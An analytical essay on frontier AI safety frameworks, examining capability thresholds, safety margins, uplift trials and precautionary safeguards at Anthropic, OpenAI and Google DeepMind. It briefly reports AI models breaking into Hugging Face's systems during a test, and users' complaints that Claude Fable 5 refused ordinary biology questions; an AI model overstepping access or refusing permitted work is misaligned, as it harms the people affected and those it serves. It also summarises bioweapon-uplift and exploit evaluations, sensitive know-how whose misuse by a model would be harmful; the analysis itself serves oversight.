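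Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its judgements on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information, and says they will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Judgement is unavoidable, but companies could publish the probabilities their experts arrive at. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published frameworks of twelve companies and found none that gave probability or severity scores for its models of how harm could occur.

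### Three meanings of "too conservative"

Someone who calls a cut-off too conservative may mean that most of its alarms are false, that it is too low given the losses at stake, or that it is lower than the policy's writers intended. Each claim needs different evidence.

Most alarms will be false whenever a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In the example, 79 of 80 models that score exactly at the cut-off are harmless. The share of false alarms among all alarms is smaller than that, because models with higher scores are more likely to be dangerous. If the models that set off the alarm had scores spread evenly from 60 to 80, about 18% of them would be dangerous, and more than four alarms in five would still be false. Even so, raising the cut-off to 70 would make things worse, because a model that scored 65 would then go unprotected, at an expected loss of 4.8 units instead of 2.0.

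In an online discussion of METR's founding proposal in 2023, one commenter predicted that correctly calibrated standards would almost inevitably seem overly conservative to human intuition, making it harder to win support for policies that worked. Another participant objected that a reasonable balance would not help much if a miss could be catastrophic, and might create a false sense of security. The first replied that people would have to trade false alarms against misses even where the end of the world was at stake. The decision rule supports that reply as long as $L$ is finite. Under the rule, someone who thinks the loss is effectively unlimited should act at any probability above zero, and only a test result that gave them certainty would reassure them.

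A record of false alarms is also weak evidence that a cut-off is too low. Suppose every model exactly at the cut-off has an independent 1.25% chance of being dangerous. The chance that $n$ such models in a row are all harmless is $(79/80)^n$, which stays above 5% until $n$ reaches 239. No developer is likely to test that many models at the cut-off before having to change the test. In practice, the cases are not independent. If specialists have put the danger point too low, that mistake affects every model, so ten false alarms in a row may all come from the same error.

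A critic needs a probability and a set of losses to show that a cut-off is too low for the losses at stake. If the developer in the example applied safeguards at a score of 50, it would accept an expected loss of 1.01 units to avoid one of 0.04, so the cut-off would be too low by its own figures. But someone who put $L$ at 1,000 instead of 100 would want to act at about 53 and would find a cut-off of 50 nearly right. A disagreement about the cut-off can therefore be a disagreement about how bad an attack would be, which more testing won't settle.

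Readers can judge whether a cut-off is lower than intended only if the policy makes the intention clear. Anthropic stated in 2025 that there might be a long period in which its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the danger to its satisfaction, and that it would apply the safeguards anyway. Proof that one of those models had been far from dangerous would not show that the policy had failed to work as intended, because Anthropic had expected such cases.

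It would be different if the authors had wanted a margin of 20 points and got 35, perhaps because the question writers had made the questions easier as a precaution of their own. Even then, the cut-off might not be too low given the possible losses. If the authors had underestimated the harm, the accidental extra margin would bring the cut-off closer to where it should be. A margin could also be far too large even if it was exactly what the authors wanted.

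### Buffers, checkpoints and alert thresholds

The margin in the example covers only uncertainty about what a score means. Real margins must also cover any capability a model gains between tests, whether through further training or because someone finds a better way to use the finished model.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, included a numerical safety margin. The company designed its tests to trigger at slightly lower capabilities than the ones that worried it, and promised to repeat them at every fourfold rise in effective compute, which it defines as a measure combining the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a model's performance has improved as much as it would have from ten times the training compute, its effective compute has risen tenfold, even if part of the improvement came from better methods.

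In 2023, the developer aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tests' trigger and the danger point, where dangerous capabilities were supposed to begin. This was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue while staff ran the evaluations. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger in one round and go untested until its effective compute had quadrupled, which would leave a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$ before the danger point. That margin allows little error, because if the buffer were really only fourfold, a model could reach the danger point just as the next round began.

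An Anthropic employee said at the time that the company had deliberately set its thresholds conservatively. He did not expect the first models that crossed them to pose serious risks without better fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) or better scaffolding. The company also planned to retest every three months to catch such improvements.

A critic of the 2023 policy doubted that a buffer would solve the problem. He asked whether Anthropic should go ahead if its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold rise would push a model over the line. In the decision rule, that 10% is the chance of an alarm, and most alarms are false. If one alarm in ten signalled real danger, the chance that the next model was dangerous would be about 1%, just under the cut-off in the example. If one in five did, the chance would be 2%, and the company should have its safeguards ready before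 it trains the model. Even with a buffer, the company can't answer his question without estimating how often its alarms are right.

By October 2024, Anthropic (2024) had decided to run full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, whichever came first. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. A calendar interval provides less protection when progress speeds up. If elicitation improved 1.9 times as fast as before, the speed-up METR later estimated for the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, six months would bring more than eleven months of progress at the old pace.

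The 2025 policy kept the fourfold trigger but called for models to be "sufficiently" far below the threshold, with headroom in case someone stole or modified a model after testing. Anthropic acknowledged that those later improvements were very difficult to estimate. If a model scored only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise. Testing the model again sooner gives the same protection as widening the margin, without lowering the cut-off for every other model.

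#### Testing for something easier

For automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier capability as a checkpoint. Its 2024 policy set the threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or to dramatically speed up AI progress. Because testing for either directly would be hard, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not independently do a wide range of software-engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. This works as a rule-out test because any system that could replace a researcher should be able to do those tasks.

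The 2025 version split the threshold into two levels and used the same checkpoint to rule out both. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the full capability. By then, Anthropic also aimed to have met, or nearly met, a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model, though not the most sophisticated state operations.

The safety margin was the gap between the checkpoint and the threshold, but nobody knew how large it was. A company could cross it in months or years, depending on how much harder it is to replace a researcher than to finish a day's programming. The checkpoint also stops being useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. It may not have passed the checkpoint, because performing a wide range of tasks autonomously is arguably a stricter requirement than the 50% success rate that defines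 the time horizon. But a company could no longer comfortably rely on such a model failing eight-hour tasks.

#### Moving the alarm

Google DeepMind builds its margin into "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger early enough that a model can't reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind likewise planned early warning evaluations that would leave an adequate safety buffer between rounds. Under the 2026 version, it may test more often or change the alert threshold if the pace of progress suggests the buffer is no longer large enough.

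When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold instead.

A developer should be able to learn from a false alarm. Suppose a model scores 62 on the invented test, and a long investigation persuades specialists that the danger point is around 88, not 80. With the same spread and the same losses, the cut-off should move from 60 to 68. Keeping it at 60 would cause more false alarms without enough extra protection to justify them. But a company under pressure to release a model could raise the cut-off for worse reasons, and an outsider who saw only the new number could not tell the difference. The company would have to publish what it had learned about the danger point and,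 ideally, what evidence it had said in advance would change its mind.

The right margin also depends on how much harder other people will try than the testers did. Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. For machine-learning research, it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does. It may therefore also use records of how much its models have sped up its own work. A developer in this position needs less allowance for undiscovered prompting tricks, but it still has to allow for better models.

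Since April 2026 the framework has also had "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks that appear at lower capabilities than the critical levels do. Google DeepMind has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for machine-learning research and misalignment, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. A tracked level is a capability threshold in its own right, with a smaller $L$ and usually a smaller $s$, whereas an alert is an early warning about a higher level. Tracked levels make the change in safeguards at the critical level less abrupt, because a model approaching it may already have some of the safeguards it would need. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described applying some protections before a model reached a critical level.

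### Margins without a stated risk tolerance

A developer can't work out the right margin until it has decided how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agrees that the danger point in the invented test is around 80, with a standard deviation of 9. If the developer will accept a 10% chance that a model at the cut-off is dangerous, the cut-off should be about 68. With the same evidence, it should be 60 for a 1.25% chance and 52 for a 0.1% chance.

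An outsider who reads only that the cut-off is 60 and that specialists expect danger at around 80 likewise cannot tell how much risk the developer accepts. The 20-point margin could come from a developer that accepts a 0.1% chance of danger and is fairly sure of its test, with a standard deviation of 6.5. It could also come from one that accepts a 10% chance and knows much less about what the scores mean, with a standard deviation of 15.6.

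A stated risk tolerance would let outsiders tell the two developers apart. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express it, like a risk threshold, as a probability and a severity of harm. The decision rule already contains a tolerance of this kind. At the cut-off, the expected loss from leaving a model unprotected is

$$pL = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

which comes to 1.25 units in the example. A company that published its losses would therefore also reveal how much risk it was prepared to take with an unprotected model. One that published neither would still be accepting some level of risk through its choice of cut-off and safeguards, but nobody else could tell how much.

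Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

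Several companies described the harm they wanted to prevent, as OpenAI did in defining severe harm, but not the probability of it they would accept. xAI specified a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. No company expressed its tolerance as probability times severity, documented how it chose a tolerance, or asked the public what it should be.

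The study also found gaps in the other inputs to the decision rule. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Without such a target, $r$, the loss that would remain, is hard to estimate. No company justified in advance the claim that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below its stated tolerance.

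Some frameworks also measured risk against what competitors were doing. In the version Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without equivalent protection, since its own model would then add little risk. If would-be attackers can already use someone else's unprotected model, the extra loss from a second one might be 10 instead of 100, and the probability at which safeguards become worthwhile rises from 1.25% to 12.5%. But when every developer reasons this way, each one that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. A fixed tolerance for the total risk would at least make this gradual loosening visible, though a company that was the only one to keep to it could lose business to less careful rivals.

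Vaguer wording makes drift harder to detect. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. In version 3.0, the company compared acceleration only with "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may reflect learning, but without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standard.

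The study grades what companies wrote, not what they do, so a company with careful internal estimates could score badly. Its criteria give companies credit for having a threshold, whether or not that threshold is sensible, so the low scores don't show whether current cut-offs are too cautious or too lax. The scores may reflect a lack of methods as well as a lack of will. Even a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and nuclear operators. A company could state the probability of harm it would accept even while risk estimates remain unreliable, because that decision is about values and doesn't require a better test.

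## Decisions taken when danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. It had not found that the model needed them, but it added them because staff could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training get a weapon. On the same day it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its ordinary safeguards. Outsiders can follow these decisions unusually well because Anthropic published the results of an uplift trial it had run. In a 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed such a trial only for Anthropic, though Meta had run one for an older model.

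### The Claude Opus 4 trial

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the two models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed. The participants were outside contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

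The control group scored 25% on average, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score, which gave an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. (It evidently used unrounded averages, since the published ones give 2.52 and 1.68.) Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. The cut-off it actually used was therefore lower than 2.8, though it never gave a figure. If the trial had been the only evidence, the two decisions would put that cut-off somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53.

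### Where the line of 2.8 came from

Anthropic first published the two threshold ratios with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before that model's trial, Anthropic had registered a different criterion. An average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate the dangerous capability, and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Anthropic said the ratios came from "further threat analysis".

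The thresholds were meant for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, hands-on skill and persistence. Anthropic applied a similar threshold to written plans to be conservative. A plan that scores 2.8 times as high probably doesn't make an attack 2.8 times as likely to succeed, because the attacker still has to carry it out. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. It doesn't show how it got 2.8 from that model, so readers can check the ratio of scores but not whether the threshold is in the right place.

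A ratio also depends on how well the control group does. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 means an assisted score of 70%, and Opus 4 fell seven points short. An uplift of 5 would have required a score of 125%, so no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but didn't define the term. If it means an average score of 80%, it equals an uplift of 3.2. If it means a gain of 80 points, it would have required a score of 105%, which is also impossible.

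How a trial is graded matters as much as where the threshold is set. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1. Deloitte had updated its rubric by the time of the Opus 4 trial, and under the new version Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was only 1.53. The change in grading seems to have lowered the result by about a quarter, though the threshold stayed the same. Opus 4 was only a tenth below the threshold, so a different rubric could easily have put it above.

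### How precise the ratio was

Anthropic reported the scores as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%, but did not define the "±" in its account of the trial. The symbol commonly refers to a standard deviation, which describes how much participants' scores varied; a standard error, which describes how far a group's average is likely to be from the average of a very large group; or a 95% margin of error, which is about two standard errors.

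The 13 points are very unlikely to be a standard error. With nine people in a group, the standard error is a third of the standard deviation, so a standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of 39. Scores that average 25% can only be that spread out if nearly everyone scores close to 0 or close to 100, and nobody who makes critical mistakes should score close to 100.

The other two readings are both plausible. If $m_c$ and $m_a$ are the average scores of the control and assisted groups, and $e_c$ and $e_a$ are their standard errors, then the uncertainty in the ratio $R$ is roughly

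$$\text{SE}(\ln R) \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{e_c}{m_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_a}{m_a}\right)^2}$$

If 13 is a standard deviation, each standard error for Opus 4 is $13/3$, or 4.3 points, and the formula gives 0.19. The factor $e^{1.96 \times 0.19}$ is about 1.44, so the 95% range runs from 2.53 divided by 1.44 to 2.53 multiplied by 1.44. The same method gives the other ranges in the table. Each percentage is the chance that the true ratio is above 2.8, for someone who knows only the trial result.

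| Model | If "±" is a standard deviation (nine people per group) | If "±" is a 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, measured uplift 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 (29%) | 1.4 to 4.4 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, measured uplift 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 (0.5%) | 0.9 to 3.0 (5%) |

So the trial could not show which side of the line Opus 4 was on. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored about 23 points lower, the control average would have been 22.5% and the ratio would have been 2.8. Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. The chance that Opus 4 was over the line, about 30%, is also far above the level at which safeguards are worthwhile under most of the decision rule's example figures, although a model just over the line is not necessarily dangerous.

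The case for treating Sonnet 4 differently is fairly good on the first reading and weaker on the second. Anthropic also tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the released version. It planned further testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. The ranges do not account for grading error. Both ratios depend on the same small control group, so an unusually weak control group would have inflated both.

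### The other evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic did not rely on the trial alone. It ran several other tests for the same threshold:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions written by Deloitte staff | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
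| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level on three |

These results conflict. On one virology task, Opus 4 exceeded a threshold meant to show that a model has the capability, though Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. On the weapons questions, it scored slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 18, but Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. The Virology Capabilities Test was no longer useful because even the older model had outscored the experts.

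Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, which called for additional evaluation under Anthropic's own scheme. Anthropic cleared it based on the evidence as a whole. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 over three days, supported treating the two models differently. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process and that Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

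Anthropic had also partly made its decision before it had these results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. A somewhat lower trial score might therefore have led to the same release. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons.

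Anthropic said it might return to its ordinary safeguards if further evaluation showed that they were enough. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) still called the activation precautionary. It also described a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The model made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for it to help. The pilot used an older model and was far too small to settle anything about Opus 4. The participants' success weakened the assumption that a novice's lack of hands-on skill would stop an attack, though only for simple procedures. Anthropic revised the Opus 4 system card twice in 2025, and the changelog lists no correction to the trial reported in the card.

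### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI faced a similar one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that could research a question over many steps, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical threats, although the company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated this way, and that the product did appear riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, also ran external tests.

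Anthropic said that it could not rule the capability out, and OpenAI said that it could not definitively rule it in. A developer could honestly make both statements whether it thought a model was 3% or 80% likely to be dangerous. An outsider therefore cannot tell from these statements how worried each company was, or whether they were equally worried.

OpenAI never seems to have answered the question for ChatGPT agent. When it released GPT-5 in August, it was similarly uncertain about the new model, so it applied the same safeguards as a precaution and described the decision in nearly the same words.

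In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, which it had not done for any earlier model in that area. By August, OpenAI was saying that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold, and it did not mention precaution. That might be shorthand, or OpenAI might have become more certain. By then it was worried about a model that might be one level above High, and it had little reason to go back and establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could have done.

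### Astra, from doubt to a finding

That model was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. The company stressed that the results were preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

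Before reaching a finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. A separate two-week pause in some training, which also affected Astra, followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The August restrictions therefore can't all be attributed to doubt about Astra's capabilities.

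By 18 August, OpenAI was referring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it concluded that Astra did.

Part of the evidence OpenAI published that day came from ExploitBench, a test in which a model is given known software flaws and must write attacks that use them. Astra scored 100%, but some of the flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI also built its own version from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

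The most important evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that worked when someone opened a web page. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

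Attacking a real browser is much closer to the feared harm than any test in the biological cases. Testers can do this on their own machine and then tell the browser's makers how to fix the flaw, but they can't do anything comparable with a pathogen. If the flaw was previously unknown, the model also can't have remembered the solution. For these reasons, testers could resolve a doubt about hacking within a month, while the doubts about biological weapons have lasted for more than a year.

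OpenAI still had to use judgement. A model meets the threshold if it produces working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's announcement described Astra in terms of the first condition, as finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a looser standard than no human intervention, and the published examples involved only one browser and one operating system. The examples might count towards the second condition, but experts led those assessments, and OpenAI did not explain how much they had helped. The evidence makes a false alarm unlikely, but an outsider could not confirm from these examples alone that Astra fully met either condition.

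### A precaution that became routine

If the original doubt is never resolved, a precautionary decision can carry over to newer models, as it has at Anthropic. The company's current policy uses the threshold CB-1, which is close to the one in doubt for Opus 4, for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, that it had "conservatively treated" the same way.

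The test results are consistent with that judgement. Opus 5 scored 80.2% and 87.2% on the two long virology tasks, and Anthropic now considers any score above 80% on them notable. It scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 5 succeeded against at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, and only success for all 10 would have raised even a low level of concern. Anthropic doubts that differences on that test reflect differences in the real world.

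Anthropic ran no uplift trial and no expert red-teaming for Opus 5, because it did not consider the model more capable than its strongest one, Claude Mythos 5. The company also has less reason than before to settle the CB-1 question. It says that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential" once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. That is sensible for deciding how to release the next model, but it means nobody learns whether the first activation was a false alarm.

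Anthropic's statements about other models are inconclusive. A third-party summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed", though the phrase may be the summariser's own. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain.

The public record on the precautionary activations looks like this:

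| Model | Threshold in doubt | What happened later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping people with basic technical training to get known weapons | Anthropic still called the safeguards precautionary in September 2025 | Never resolved |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biological and chemical | OpenAI repeated the precaution for GPT-5 | Never resolved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | OpenAI assessed later models as High, and then Astra as Critical | Overtaken by newer models |
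| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | CB-1 | Anthropic kept the safeguards and considered the exact answer less important | Not resolved |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI found on 1 September that the model met the threshold | Confirmed |

Neither company appears to have declared any of these cases a false alarm. But only Astra's case produced a clear answer, so one confirmation and no retractions are weak evidence of how often precaution is warranted.

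### What supported the judgement on CB-2

Anthropic was more definite about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need, from designing a weapon to deploying it. Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold, even though the model did very well on the automated tests meant to give early warning.

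Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped run two of these tests. In the first, the model was given a set of RNA sequences, each with a score for some unnamed property. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that scored as high as possible. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 skilled people since 2018. On average, Opus 5 beat three-quarters of them at both prediction and design. In the second test, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Without specialised software, Opus 5 did better than a basic use of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on proteins.

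The model could not have memorised the answers, because the data were unpublished. But Anthropic considers the tested skills necessary, not sufficient, for designing new biological agents, so the tests can't show that a model has crossed CB-2. Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead on most of the tests, so the scores alone gave Anthropic no reason to consider Opus 5 the weaker model.

The reason was the models' performance on a longer task, in which Anthropic asked them to plan, on their own, a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. They had to design 30 proteins that would attach to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced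 no designs, and no output at all for the last eight hours. Both runs had become stuck checking their own work. Opus 5 showed a milder sign of the same weakness in the RNA test, where it scored slightly below Mythos 5 on most measures when both models were given earlier attempts to improve on.

This is some evidence that Opus 5 is worse at long scientific projects, but it comes from only three runs, and the version Anthropic released may behave differently. The runs also only rank the two models. Concluding that Opus 5 is below CB-2 depends on Anthropic's June judgment that Mythos 5 is below it too. Critics argue that CB-2 is so demanding that a company might never declare it crossed. Anthropic points out that even expert researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. A team that stopped Opus 5 from endlessly checking its work might have got all 30 designs.

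## The argument that thresholds are systematically too cautious

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and users soon found that it refused to answer basic questions about mitochondria. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, couldn't get an answer even to "hello". He suspected that the biology in his chat history had caused the refusal, and called it a nightmare for one company to decide what people may ask.

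An anonymous biologist went further in a guest blog post, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argues that anyone who calls a technology unusually dangerous has to prove it, that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims, and that abilities grow gradually enough for society to respond as problems appear. The biologist calls Anthropic's concerns "more theological than empirical".

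Neither critic sets out the full case that thresholds are systematically too cautious. A strong version of it has four premises:

1. Tests are easier than the real task, so models reach the cut-off score before they become dangerous.
2. Several people each add a safety margin, and the margins multiply.
3. Developers respond to ambiguous results by adding safeguards, and they rarely remove them.
4. Models past the cut-off have been in use since May 2025 without the feared catastrophe.

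### Tests that are easier than the real task

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives the fullest version of the first premise in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that people who assess new technologies mistake access to instructions for skill. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists in Russia designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until people from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments.

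She also points out that turning a pathogen into a weapon requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and finding a way to spread it, and that each stage needs different skills. Most assessments cover only the first stage.

The same logic applies to small groups, although making one batch of something is easier than running a Soviet weapons plant. An earlier essay, *Propaganda or Science*, proposed the rule that, before restricting a model, someone should show that the information it provides is what would-be attackers are missing.

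#### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

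The participants had to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

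The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

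Models that outscored virologists on written questions made no visible difference to whether novices could finish the work. The transcripts suggest this was partly because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong and novices couldn't tell. The models' step-by-step instructions for growing cells were usable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, which is too few to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant result. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

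The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks after the trial, which produced the estimate of 1.42. They estimated a probability of about 85% that the models helped at all on a typical task. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the interval for a typical task runs from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times. This rules out a tenfold effect but very few of the other effect sizes that people disagree about.

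A modest gain on each task could also add up. If the models made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent steps, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this, since the pooled estimate of the gain for the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), but a weapon takes more than three steps.

#### Why the result doesn't carry over to 2026

The result applies to the models and users of mid-2025. A newer model that gets the DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced, and people are also getting better at using models. In the trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It hasn't published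 a laboratory trial to support this, and nobody else appears to have published one with 2026 models.

The design could also have distorted the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but, unlike an attacker, they weren't allowed to study outside their sessions.

More than half of the people who worked without models grew cells, though specialists had thought sterile technique was hard to learn without a mentor. This counts against the sceptics, because hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggests, at least for the simpler steps.

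#### From easy tests to low cut-offs

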